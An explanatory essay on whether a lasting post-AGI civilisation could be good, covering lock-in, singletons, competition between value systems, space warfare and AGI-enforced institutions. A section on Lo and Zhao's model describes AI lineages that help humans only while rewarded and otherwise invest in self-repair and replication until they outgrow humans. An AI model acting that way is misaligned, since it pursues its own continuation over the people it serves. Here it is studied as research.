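# Can a stable future after advanced AI be a good one?

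## The question and the case for pessimism

Researchers who study "post-AGI equilibria" ask what lasting condition civilisation might reach after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, and whether it would be good. AGI means AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do. A society with AGI and capable robots could run its firms, armies and ministries without human labour. Writers on the subject disagree about whether such a society could last in any good form, and the most pessimistic view is that only dystopias would endure.

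The heads of the leading AI companies have written mainly about the early benefits. Foresight Institute's *After AGI*, a workshop page from a non-profit that promotes new technology, collects their forecasts. Dario Amodei of Anthropic expects AI to compress a century of biological progress into a decade, Sam Altman of OpenAI describes massive shared prosperity within a few years, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind foresees an end to all disease. These forecasts leave open who would hold power afterward and whether that arrangement would last ten years or ten million.

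For most of history the longer question would have seemed pointless, because no arrangement lasted. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives reasons to expect this instability to end. Rulers die, they cannot fix the values of the next generation, and the institutions they leave behind do not reliably carry out their wishes. Technology could remove each of these limits. New inventions also disrupt stable societies, but they would stop once nothing important remained to invent. The essay compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably but still ends up in one slot. The comparison shows that past instability does not prove that instability will continue, but it does not show that civilisation will settle as the ball does.

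### Terms

A civilisation is in a stable state, or equilibrium, when it tends to restore itself after a disturbance, as a thermostat restores a room's temperature after someone opens a window. Stability comes in degrees, since no thermostat can keep a room warm through a long enough power cut. A terminal state is a stable state that civilisation never leaves. Similarly, a gambler may recover from a losing streak, but not after running out of both money and credit, because they can no longer place the bet that would win the money back.

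Technological maturity is the condition in which people or machines have developed nearly every technology that is physically possible and useful. Some individual tools, such as the spoon, are roughly mature already. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) proposes the Technological Completion Conjecture, which holds that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, civilisation will obtain all the important basic capabilities that some possible technology could give it. The order of discovery would then not affect which capabilities it ends up with. Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false, for instance if some possible technology is too difficult to develop with any amount of effort. The conjecture concerns only what a civilisation would be able to do, so it does not predict what the civilisation would choose to do.

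Path dependence is the dependence of later outcomes on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. The QWERTY keyboard layout was developed for typewriters in the nineteenth century and survives on telephones, which have no typebars. Lock-in is path dependence on the largest scale, in which values, institutions or the division of resources become fixed for an extremely long time. Forethought adopts a definition from Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, under which a feature of the world locks in at a given time if its long-run form was notably uncertain before then and much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in world may still change under this definition. If either the United States or China became the single dominant power after AGI, that could permanently narrow the range of possible futures even if the country's form of government later changed beyond recognition. *What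 is lock-in?* includes a stricter definition, also proposed by Riedel, under which values lock in when an AGI singleton holds them and they do not change over time.

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and territory. Great powers now have no authority above them that can settle their disputes and enforce the ruling, as courts and police can for neighbours who quarrel over a fence. A singleton would fill that role. It need not be a dictator, and Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that keeps the peace and otherwise stays almost undetectable, and a moral code whose followers favour one another so consistently that everyone else finds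 it worthwhile to join.

### The argument in five premises

The case for pessimism combines doubts that different writers have raised separately. Its premises are these:

1. Civilisation will eventually settle into a state that lasts.
2. It will settle either through competition, with nobody in charge, or through control by a singleton.
3. Competition removes what is valuable wherever the valuable thing does not help its owner to compete.
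4. Control brings tyranny or stasis.
5. Even a settled world that treated everyone kindly would lack striving and real stakes, and would therefore not be worth having.

If all five are true, no lasting future is a good one.

Premise 1 is supported by an argument that looks almost mathematical. Bostrom observes that a closed system with finitely many possible states must eventually settle into one of them or repeat itself. This is weaker than the premise, because a civilisation that alternated between good and bad forever would also satisfy it, and it sets no date by which anything must happen. Bostrom doesn't think the actual world is cyclical, since the universe has existed for only a finite time, and humanity for far too little of it to have gone through its possible conditions. He does consider repeated collapse and recovery as one of four broad futures, alongside extinction, a plateau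 near the present human condition, and a posthuman condition with radically changed capacities. For that cycle to continue forever, it would need a finely calibrated cause, strong enough to bring down every advanced civilisation but too weak ever to wipe out the species. He expects such a cycle to end eventually, which gives premise 1 some support. Holden Karnofsky is more cautious. He argued at length that this century may be the most important in history, partly because AI could produce societies that stay stable for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, on his blog Cold Takes, he then identified this step as a weakness of his case and called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy".

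Premise 2 assumes that values can stop changing in only two ways. The economist Robin Hanson described both in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, where he complained that the philosopher William MacAskill had conflated them despite their being very different. In the first, an immortal power with stable values takes over the world and forbids deviation. The second needs no such power, because rivals with less useful values lose ground through competition until few of them remain. These may not be the only ways. Forethought mentions a world in which defence is so much easier than attack that a balance of power lasts indefinitely, and in which countries bind themselves by treaties that AGI enforces. Nobody rules that world or can take much from anybody else. Bostrom's shared moral code also fits the premise badly, since it counts as a singleton by his definition but has no ruler.

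*Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) illustrates premise 3 with an imagined Friday evening in 2027. Three rival AI systems that book restaurant tables in San Francisco learn to make phantom bookings to be sure of seats for their users. The restaurants' AIs overbook in response, pricing algorithms treat the false bookings as demand, and the evening ends with empty tables in fully booked restaurants and hundreds of people without dinner. Every system has done what its owner wanted. Economists would call this negative-sum competition, which leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. The pessimist expects the same at the scale of civilisations, in arms races or in the scramble for resources in space that Joe Carlsmith described in a 2025 talk. But Trivedi and colleagues also give a reason for doubt, stressing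 that one set of agents with one set of incentives can usually sustain many different equilibria, some much better than others. They warn of landing in a bad equilibrium that is hard or impossible to leave, but they don't claim that every competitive equilibrium is bad.

Premise 4 relies on the loss of outside correction. Bostrom points out that when a single state adopts a ruinous economic system today, rivals may overtake it, some of its people may emigrate, foreign inventions filter in, and the example of better-run countries encourages reformers. A singleton has no neighbours, so its subjects would have none of this help. This makes a bad singleton very hard to correct, but it does not show that a singleton must be bad. Bostrom suggests that a good one could keep a variety of societies inside its borders as insurance against its own errors. So the premise needs a further argument that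 power on this scale corrupts whoever holds it, or that security against every challenge also prevents improvement.

Premises 1 to 4 are about which states last. They use words of praise and blame, but a pessimist and an optimist could agree entirely on what is valuable and still disagree about whether it would survive competition or a world government. Premise 5, which has a classic statement in William James, is about what is good. On this premise, a kind world would not be worth having even if it lasted forever.

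The pessimist's conclusion can therefore survive the failure of either half of the argument. If someone designs a world order that is demonstrably stable and humane, Premise 5 still stands, and the pessimist will call the result a comfortable waste. If philosophers show that a life without real stakes can be excellent, competitors could still crowd such lives out. An optimist has to show that the same state can both last and be worth having.

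### A two-state example

A small calculation makes the first half more exact. Let civilisation always be in one of two states, good or bad. In any century a good state turns bad with probability *a*, and a bad state turns good with probability *b*. Write *g* for the share of time that civilisation spends in the good state over the long run. Falls happen in a share *g* × *a* of all centuries, and recoveries in a share (1 − *g*) × *b*. In the long run the two must match, because civilisation cannot fall twice without recovering in between. Setting them equal gives

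*g* = *b* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose *a* is 0.1%, a risk too small for anyone to notice in a lifetime, and *b* is 0, so any loss is final. The chance that civilisation keeps its good state for *n* centuries is then 0.999 to the power *n*. The chance that it has lost that state is about 63% after 1,000 centuries and above 99% after 5,000.

If *a* stays the same and *b* rises to 0.9%, the formula gives 0.9 / (0.1 + 0.9), so 90% of the long run is good. Good periods last 1,000 centuries on average and bad ones about 111. Although no state is permanent, a person might reasonably choose this future over a permanent but mediocre one.

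In these terms, the thesis that only dystopias are stable is the claim that *a* is above zero and *b* is zero. The two parts need separate evidence. Historical evidence of how free societies decay bears on *a*, but the thesis also requires that bad societies never recover, or recover too rarely to matter. With *b* at 0.001%, for example, the good share is only about 1%. If both rates were zero, the two states would be equally stable, and civilisation would stay in whichever it entered first.

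The example also assumes that the rates stay constant, and its result depends heavily on that. Suppose *a* starts at 0.1% and falls by a hundredth of its current value each century. The chance of losing the good state over unlimited time is then only about 9.5%. *a* could plausibly fall. Forethought expects advanced technology to reduce both environmental surprises and leaders' unforced errors, and expects technological maturity to end the upheavals that come from new inventions. But the same changes would protect a tyranny, so *b* would also shrink if the bad state came first.

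### Between dystopia and the best

A debate about whether the future will be "valuable or dystopian" leaves out many possible futures. A dystopia is bad in itself, but a future that isn't dystopian can still be far less good than it could have been.

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) defines the upper part of the scale. The best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. A near-best future, which MacAskill also calls eutopia, achieves at least 90% of that value, and a "mostly-great" future at least 50%. The paper defines these percentages through gambles. Calling eutopia more than twice as good as another future means that a 50-50 gamble between eutopia and near-term extinction would be better than a guarantee of that other future.

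The essay then describes a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live wonderfully happy lives, on Earth or elsewhere, free to do almost anything that harms no one. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals suffer very little. Forethought argues that even this world could miss most of the value within reach. Its people might stay few when a galaxy of flourishing lives was possible, own digital minds as property, or ban some of the best things in life because they seemed unnatural. To illustrate the stakes, the essay supposes that the chance of survival is 80% and that surviving futures are worth, on average, a tenth of the best possible future. Making survival certain would then add 2 percentage points of the attainable value (0.2 × 0.1), while making every surviving future as good as possible would add 72 (0.8 × 0.9), or 36 times as much. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025)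 therefore treats improving surviving futures as a separate project from preventing extinction.

These figures depend on a demanding view of value, which Forethought concedes is not intuitively obvious. Someone who thinks that what matters is for people to live as they wish will place common-sense utopia near the top of the scale. A contribution to the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also argues that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best could still be vastly better than the present, with real joy and freedom. This matters most for premises 3 and 4 of the pessimistic argument. Competition or control might well deprive civilisation of most of the value it could have had and still leave people far better off than they are now, so showing a large loss is not enough to show that only dystopias last.

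### How the question became a research subject

Researchers began to hold meetings on these questions in 2025. On 14 July the computer scientist David Duvenaud, with Nora Ammann, Raymond Douglas and Jan Kulveit, ran a workshop on "Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria" during ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Schaeffer (2025), who attended, published notes as *Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria Workshop at ICML 2025*. The announcement, *Upcoming workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria*, asked which positive equilibria are stable, "if any", and whether future civilisations have several distinct basins of attraction (sets of starting points from which a system ends up in the same resting place). It also asked whether Malthusian conditions, in which populations grow until they use up every surplus, make it hard to preserve values that do not help anyone compete. Two speakers disagreed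 directly about whether rivalry between states erodes citizens' welfare.

In *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, which supported the event, Duvenaud judged that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible path on which human interests are respected after AGI. He said there was "basically no plan or positive vision", and worried that a workshop would give the impression that experts were calmly handling the situation. He also wished that he and his colleagues had pressed the speakers for more precise hypotheses, even implausible ones.

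The verdict is one organiser's opinion after a day of short talks, in a field that he calls undeveloped. It is also about a course of events, and a good stable state might exist even though nobody knows how to reach it. Duvenaud also does not claim to have shown that people must lose. He told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, that even AI that faithfully serves particular people or groups could leave civilisation pursuing growth for its own sake. But in the same interview he admitted to the host, Wiblin, that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans could not keep collecting a small share of the wealth for ever. He thought only that they would be in a very vulnerable position.

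The second workshop took place in San Diego on 3 December 2025. Its announcement, *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Economics, Culture, and Governance*, assumed that AI will transform the world and that people will be able to control it or align it with their aims, and asked, "what next?" This assumption set aside the danger that most AI safety research addresses, so the organisers could ask about politically stable ways to redistribute economic power, or about cultures in which AIs are active participants. The draft programme included a talk by Beren Millidge on when competition leads to recognisable values, which is the research question behind premise 3.

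The organisers changed the emphasis for the third workshop, on 23 and 24 May 2026 in Berkeley. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* asked what good stable states people might hope to reach and what they should do now to prepare. The first speaker listed was Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, whose talk was titled "A typical, reasonably-good future".

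## Unrestrained competition between value systems

Suppose that after AGI nobody is in charge, and that whatever grows fastest comes to hold nearly everything. Bostrom's 2004 paper *The Future of Human Evolution* describes two ways such a world could become ever more productive while losing what people care about. Both involve uploads, which are human minds copied into software. In the first, uploads find it cheaper to hire specialised programs to do their arithmetic, choose their words and manage their affairs than to keep those abilities themselves. They contract out one part of the mind after another until the economy is a network of efficient modules, possibly with no conscious beings in it. In the second, minds stay conscious but do nothing except work. An upload that spends time on jokes, music or friends produces less than a rival that only works, so the rival can afford more copies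 of itself.

Bostrom answers the objection that evolution gave people humour and music in the first place by suggesting that some of these traits may have spread because they are hard to fake. A good joke, for example, shows that the teller has a quick mind. Minds that could prove their quality more easily, for instance by letting a trusted inspector examine them, would not need to joke for that purpose. He presents both accounts as possibilities and does not claim that either is likely.

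*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) develops a more exact version for the settlement of space. In Hanson's model, ships called seeds fly between stars and found colonies, which build and launch more seeds. The first seed to reach a star keeps it, because nobody can enforce a claim to an empty star against ships that travel at a large fraction of the speed of light. Hanson assumes that technology has stopped improving, and that colonists want different things and are free to pursue them.

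Let *N* be the number of seeds that each colony launches, and *A* the number that must set out for one to survive the trip. Each colony then has *N*/*A* surviving offspring. Suppose this ratio were 2 at the leading edge of settlement. Some colonists could launch earlier or send their seeds further, lose up to half of their surviving offspring, and still maintain their numbers. They would pull ahead and become the new leading edge. This can happen whenever the ratio is above 1, so at a stable leading edge it must be exactly 1. A colony there that launches a million seeds can expect one to survive, and it has used all of its star's resources to stay in front.

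Hanson expects colonists who fall behind to keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the frontier instead of staying to build something that lasts. He compares this expansion to a wildfire that consumes the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. Despite its title, the paper predicts that large resources will go unused, with nobody left who would stay and use them well. Hanson offers this as an explanation of why astronomers see so many stars that nobody seems to have exploited.

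He concedes that the model largely ignores slower waves of settlers with other preferences, who might live on what the first wave left behind. A second wave travelling at 79% of the first wave's speed would reach about half the volume, since volume grows with the cube of distance. *Space races*, a paper from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives another reason for doubt. Hanson's seeds make short hops, so selection has many generations to act on. If probes cross very long distances in one flight, few generations separate the first settlers from the last, and selection has less opportunity to change what they want.

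### Agreement and its limits

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith analysed the problem more fully in his July 2025 talk *Can Goodness Compete?*. He distinguishes between labour, the values that direct it and the thing valued. When parents hire a guard to protect their sleeping children, the labour is the guard's, the values are the parents' and the thing valued is the children. Carlsmith is sure that human labour will eventually lose to machine labour in almost every field, and he thinks that people who expect human priests and poets to keep their jobs have not faced this. But human values could still prosper if AIs acted on them, as the guard acts on the parents' values.

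Carlsmith then supposes that AI alignment works perfectly, so that pointing an AI at a good goal is no harder than pointing it at a bad one. Good values might still lose because of their content. For example, someone who refuses to lie is at a disadvantage against a liar, even if both have equally obedient AIs. He thinks this is the clearest way to understand why some people still worry about the future even when they imagine that engineers have solved alignment.

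Competition does some of its damage through negative-sum races, such as arms races. Everyone in such a race has a reason to want an agreement, and Carlsmith is optimistic that better technology will make agreements easier to reach and enforce.

He considers failures of the strategy-stealing assumption a harder problem. The assumption, which he takes from an essay by Paul Christiano, is that agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage because they can copy whatever works for anyone else. For example, someone who wants to fill the universe with happy minds and a competing machine that wants to fill it with paperclips both need territory, energy and weapons, and can get them by the same methods. They behave differently only at the end, when they use what they have gained to make minds or paperclips.

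Carlsmith's counterexample is the "locust," an agent that wants only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner. The paperclip machine would never do that, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips, so it would sign a treaty against burning galaxies. A locust would gain nothing from such a treaty, because it wants to burn them. Agents with good values can copy the locust only by destroying the resources they hoped to use.

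The cosmic race can be either kind of problem. Carlsmith cites it as a standard negative-sum case, which it is if the colonists race reluctantly. But selection in Hanson's model also acts on preferences, so after enough generations the colonists at the front care mainly about staying there, and none of them wants the treaty. An agreement would therefore have to come early. This fits Hanson's later argument (2008) that settlers' behaviour depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during one crucial era.

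Carlsmith lists several other disadvantages that good values might have:

- Good agents may refuse to lie, cheat or steal.
- The most competitive strategy may itself involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny. The economic success of liberal societies is weak evidence against this, because it covers about a century and a small sample of possible political systems.
- Good agents may have to protect something fragile, such as biological human beings.
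- They may spend resources on keeping their values from drifting, while rivals don't care what their successors want.
- Bad values may be easier to spread by persuasion.
- Good agents may stop to think. A less reflective rival can adopt a cruel strategy that it would have rejected after a moment's thought, and win because it never took the moment.

In a comment on the published transcript, a reader adds that space might contain a weapon able to destroy everything, which would have to be policed everywhere at once. A race to launch probes would then favour whoever was least careful about this danger.

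Carlsmith admits, when an audience member raises it, that the argument has a weakness, which is that he can choose the rival that good values face. Some possible value system would almost certainly have an advantage over good ones, so the strategy-stealing assumption is bound to fail against some imaginable rival. But that rival would have to exist, and real bad agents may have scruples and vulnerable dependants of their own. Which value system is more competitive also depends on the circumstances, just as, in Carlsmith's example, a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

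Carlsmith answered that the problem can begin without anyone creating a pure locust. An organisation that comes to value its own size for its own sake may grow a little faster than one that wants size for another purpose, and each further step in that direction offers the same advantage. Another questioner suggested that markets reward goodness, because firms compete to give people what they want. Carlsmith replied that markets serve preferences in proportion to the wealth behind them. A market in which unconscious machines traded paperclips for staples would be efficient, but no conscious being would benefit from it.

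### How fast a small advantage wins

Let one value system hold 99% of all resources and grow at 2% a year, while a rival holds 1% and grows at 3%. The larger system starts 99 times ahead, and the ratio between them shrinks by 1% a year. If growth compounds continuously, the two are equal when e to the power 0.01*t* is 99, so

*t* = ln(99) / 0.01 ≈ 460 years.

After another 460 years, the rival holds 99%. The starting shares matter little, since even a rival that began with one millionth of the total would reach an equal share after about 1,380 years. The gap in growth rates matters more, because cutting it to a tenth of a percentage point would make the process take ten times as long.

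This calculation needs several assumptions, and the first is that a falling share does harm. When it is overtaken, the slower system has about 9,800 times its starting wealth. If it can defend its property, its members may live very well and need not care that the rival owns more. They are in danger only if the rival can use its greater wealth to take theirs.

The calculation also assumes that the slower system does not respond. For most of the 460 years, it is by far the stronger system and could make terms with its rival, stop it from growing or copy it. Suppose the gap exists because the slower system spends on music and leisure what the other reinvests. Its members could postpone this spending, grow at 3% and keep their 99% share for as long as growth continues. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, credits the researcher Carl Shulman with the first argument of this kind, in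 which groups compete hard for a time and pursue their real values once they are safe. In space, carrying those values along might slow a probe only slightly. A probe slower than its rivals by one part in a trillion would be only a hundredth of a light-year behind them after ten billion light-years. Assadi doubts, however, that people would give up present consumption for such remote benefits.

Unlimited growth is the least realistic assumption. If resources ran out when the whole economy was 1,000 times its original size, growth would end after about 333 years with the rival holding 22%. After that, the outcome would depend on whether anyone could take resources from others.

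Real growth is also uneven, and this changes what selection favours. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) uses the rule that the type with the highest average logarithm of growth wins in the long run. A reckless type with a 90% chance of tripling each generation and a 10% chance of being wiped out multiplies by 2.7 per generation on average, but its chance of lasting 50 generations is about 0.5%. A cautious type that grows by half every generation will almost certainly outlive it. When disasters are common enough, competition therefore favours some of the caution that Carlsmith fears it would select against.

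### Attack and defence in space

If defenders in space can hold what they have against much richer attackers, they can survive being outgrown. Beren Millidge argues in *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* that defenders can hold out, though he warns that he is not a physicist and may be wrong about specific points. *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, argues that invasion fleets are at a disadvantage because they have to brake. An attacker can use huge launchers at home to bring ships close to the speed of light, but has none at the destination to stop them. The ships must carry fuel for braking, and the launchers must accelerate that fuel too. At speeds well below that of light, a rocket that slows down by five times its exhaust speed has to start braking with about 148 times its final mass, so the attacker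 must launch about 148 tonnes for every tonne that arrives ready to fight.

Weapons that do not have to stop avoid this disadvantage, and they give little warning. A projectile fired from a million light-years away at 99% of the speed of light arrives about 10,000 years after the light from its launch. At 99.9999%, the interval is about one year. A laser beam gives no warning, but the attacker cannot redirect it after firing, so it is useful only against targets with predictable positions. Such weapons can destroy a settlement, but they cannot capture the resources a locust needs to grow.

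In a video on intergalactic war, Wiblin uses Millidge's analysis to argue that mature civilisations would probably keep whatever galaxies they settled first. Carlsmith is unpersuaded, and is amazed by how often people tell him they are confident that defence wins. The reader who commented on his transcript put the chance that defence wins at about 80%, and concluded that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose about 20% of the future's value in expectation.

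That estimate leaves out unclaimed territory. In Hanson's model, whoever lands first at a star keeps it, and defending it takes no resources, but colonists still burn their resources racing for unclaimed stars. Secure borders would protect the good societies that already exist without slowing the race, and a society that started late or travelled slowly would end up with less territory.

### Choice or selection

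Assadi, who wrote at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls a future "evolutionary" when competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is the rise of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but their land fed more people, so they tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, without anyone deciding that the world should farm.

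Competition between societies seems weaker today than in the past. Many countries restrict nuclear power more tightly than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and relaxing the rules would probably help them compete, yet no rival has conquered them for it. Assadi gives two reasons why this freedom to keep uncompetitive practices may be temporary. First, people are now far richer than subsistence requires, but if a fixed stock of resources can yield only limited wealth, income per person must eventually stop growing, and population growth could then use up the surplus. Second, technology changes so fast that the practices best suited to one period have no time to spread before the next begins. If technology stopped changing, they would have that time. Competition could therefore shape societies most thoroughly at technological maturity, the same condition that seemed to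 promise stability.

Assadi identifies three conditions that could let people choose how to live rather than adopt whatever competition requires. One is a world government with the power to ban practices that nobody wants but everybody adopts in self-defence. Another is strong coordination among many independent parties. The third is a defensive advantage so large that communities can ignore their competitors, as hunter-gatherers on remote islands could before farmers had ships that could reach them.

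Coordination without a government has worked on a small scale. In the 1970s the fishers of Alanya in Turkey divided their waters into numbered spots, drew lots for them and moved along one spot each day. This gave everyone a turn at the best spots and a reason to watch for cheats. Rival powers find coordination harder because they cannot commit themselves to keeping an agreement. Two states may agree that one of them has a 60% chance of winning a war, and may be willing to divide the disputed land 60-40. But the favoured state would be stronger once it had its share, and nothing would stop it from demanding more.

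Assadi considers remedies such as money held in escrow, or robots the rivals build together to enforce a treaty. A programming contest in 2015 shows how the second idea could fail. Contestants had to write software for inspecting nuclear warheads that would secretly give false results but look sound to expert judges. The winning program let an object with very little fissile material pass as a real weapon, so a state could have got credit for dismantling warheads it still had.

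If an evolutionary future is unavoidable when all three conditions fail, its probability is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither).

Someone who puts these at 70%, 60% and 50% should put the chance at 21% or more, before allowing for the possibility of extinction. If the three figures were equal, each would have to be under about 22% to bring the bound below 1%. Assadi recommends no particular numbers, but argues that dismissing the danger requires a good deal of confidence about distant politics or physics.

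The conditions also partly help with locusts. Nobody can make a treaty with locusts, but everyone else could agree to prevent their creation before any exist. Carlsmith accepts that this would deal with them, although the other disadvantages on his list would still need answers. The agreement would not stop locusts that evolved elsewhere, so a civilisation that had restrained its own competition could still lose to fully grown power-seekers from another galaxy. The only reassurance Carlsmith offers is his guess that life is so rare that nobody is within reach.

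### A model of humans and AI evolving together

Carlsmith assumes that good futures need powerful agents who are trying to bring them about. In a November 2026 draft, Lo and Zhao model a different possibility, in which selection may favour AI systems that help people even if those systems do not care about people at all.

The model's population consists of AI instances, each a fixed amount of computing power. Instances that share a design form a lineage. In every training and deployment cycle, an instance either puts all its resources into replication or spends a fraction *c* of them on serving humans, which Lo and Zhao call aligned behaviour. With probability *p*, a shared failure, such as a flaw in common software, hits every instance of a lineage at once. Humans then restore each helpful instance with probability *s* and each unhelpful one with probability 1 − *s*, so *s* measures how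 accurately they direct their help. Lineages may also have some ability to restore themselves, and *h* is the ratio of that ability to humans' ability to restore them.

Helping costs a lineage growth in ordinary times but works as insurance against the shared failure. If humans offer nothing except restoration, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *h*) / (2*s* − 1),

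with negative results counted as 0 and results above 1 counted as 1. Take a 2% chance of failure per cycle and a service that costs 10% of resources. With perfect targeting and complete dependence on humans, the favoured share is 20%. It falls to about 10% when the lineage can restore itself a tenth as well as humans can, and to zero at about a fifth. If the lineage stays completely dependent but humans judge correctly less than about 86% of the time, the share is also zero. When *s* is one half, humans reward everybody alike and helping never pays.

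Both requirements can erode. An AI lineage may invest in repairing itself. Once self-repair gives more protection per unit of resources than serving humans does, selection abruptly starts to favor self-repair instead. If the AI population grows while the amount of human help stays fixed, each system's share can also shrink until it is no longer worth earning. On the human side, checking which systems deserve help takes effort, but the benefits may go to everyone. When they do, people who don't check do better than those who do, and accurate targeting dies out.

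Even if selection preserves some helpful behaviour, humans may not survive. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful activity raises human population growth, that self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong per unit of activity and can grow without limit, at least half of all AI activity must be helpful for humans to survive. The 20% in the example would fall far short if AI could outgrow humans unaided. Rewards in ordinary times are more effective than rescue after disasters. Selection favours complete alignment when the extra reward a helpful instance can expect makes up for what it loses by helping, but humans can provide that reward only while they control something that AI lineages need.

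In this model, AI that cannot restore itself at all can't drive the human population to zero. As humans decline, they restore fewer machines, the next failures shrink the AI population, and humans recover. In one simulation, this cycle began again once humans were numerous, so both populations survived without settling into a comfortable balance. If AI can sustain its own growth, the outcome becomes a race. More humans provide more restoration, which makes helping them more worthwhile, but the growing AI population also does more harm as long as too little of its activity is helpful. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations with the same starting point but different timings of failures, and humans won within ten human generations in 52% of them.

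That figure depends on the chosen parameters and is not a forecast. The model also counts people but doesn't measure how they live, so a thriving human population in it could be free or miserable. It does show that competition can sustain behaviour that is good for others, but only while those others have something to offer and can tell who has earned it.

### How bad would a locust world be?

Carlsmith came to regret the word "locust" because it makes the answer sound obvious. Agents that want only power would still have to build spaceships, solve new problems and outthink each other, so he expects them to be superintelligent and to keep learning. An audience member doubted this and proposed a mindless blight that simply spreads. Carlsmith agreed that one could exist, but thought strong competition would probably eliminate anything too stupid to adapt.

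Consciousness might come with intelligence. If any mind that models itself and its surroundings well enough is conscious, selection could not remove consciousness without also removing an ability the mind needs. Carlsmith calls this an open question. He is more doubtful that pleasure and beauty would survive. Pleasure would survive if it were bound up with getting what one wants. Evolution produced the gazelle, which is beautiful, but its methods resemble those that produce missiles, which he doesn't find especially beautiful. Allies in a locust world would have reasons to cooperate, but few to be kind to anyone too weak to return the favour. There might be more variety than in a universe of paperclips, with strategies constantly displacing one another as in an ecosystem.

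The opposing case rests on the fact that two qualities that usually occur together tend to separate when there is strong selection for only one of them. Human workers have to be conscious, rested and reasonably content to do good work, so employers today get some of what is valuable along with what is useful. Bostrom's uploads lose what is valuable because they can buy what is useful separately. Nobody knows whether the two can really be separated in minds, and the answer would greatly affect how much a locust world was worth.

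Assadi notes that evolutionary processes largely produced the present world, which contains much that is good, so a future that nobody chose is not necessarily worthless. He also suggests that competition to be better at their jobs might lead digital minds to feel more joy in their work or more fear of doing it badly. If both feelings raised output equally, selection would not favor either. Carlsmith compares a world of locusts to nature today, which some people love and others regard as mostly suffering, and he adds that the locusts would still have wars. He thinks people should try to prevent such a world because it could plausibly be terrible, even though the attempt would require forms of control that also frighten him.

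## A world order that cannot be overturned

The control that frightens Carlsmith would have to last as long as the competition it held back, which in space could mean billions of years, far longer than any government has lasted. Karnofsky admitted in Cold Takes that his treatment of lock-in was based only on some informal notes by the physicist Jess Riedel, who later developed the argument with two co-authors. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) argues that AGI would make it technically possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The paper says little about whether anyone would choose to build them.

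### Building an order that lasts

The argument assumes AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. It also assumes that most of the world's economic and military power supports the new institution at the start.

Such an institution needs an accurate record of its purpose. Writing preserves too little, since nobody can now ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would think of a new medical technology. With AGI, the founders could store a whole mind, either a copy of a human mind or an AI that had questioned them at length about difficult cases. Machines can repair random damage to digital records by comparing copies. If each copy has a one in 1,000 chance of an error at a given place, the chance that most copies are wrong there is about three in a million with three copies and about one in 100 million with five. These figures hold only if the copies fail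 independently, so the institution would keep them on different continents and eventually in different solar systems. In the past, values changed a little whenever one generation taught them to the next, and exact storage removes that source of change.

Someone must also apply the stored values to new situations, and an AI may change its goals as it learns about the world. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, and an AI's might be too. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes running a fresh copy of the original judge for each important decision. MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, compares this to a Supreme Court that could ask Madison and Hamilton what they meant. The fresh copy has had no time to drift, but it needs a briefing, and a slanted briefing could change its ruling. The institution could therefore run many copies, give each the facts in a different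 order, and let them debate and vote. If they still disagreed, it could choose a safe option and keep its AIs away from the question in future. In the extreme case, it could stop all philosophy or all technological change.

Enforcement has always depended on people. Soldiers, police officers and officials can refuse orders, and a coup often starts in the army or succeeds because the army stands aside. Replacing these people with loyal AI systems would remove that risk to the regime, and could also make a popular rebellion hopeless. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent roughly as much computing power as a human brain uses, or more. AGI should make computing far cheaper, so a rich state could afford a full-time AI monitor for every citizen. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect that much less monitoring would be enough. The institution would mainly have to stop people from making weapons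 of mass destruction, building a rival power, or leaving for parts of space it did not control.

They think making the AIs loyal is easier in this setting than in the scenarios most AI safety discussions consider. The systems need only human-level ability, and they can be slow and expensive, because the institution can ban the faster, riskier designs that would otherwise outcompete them.

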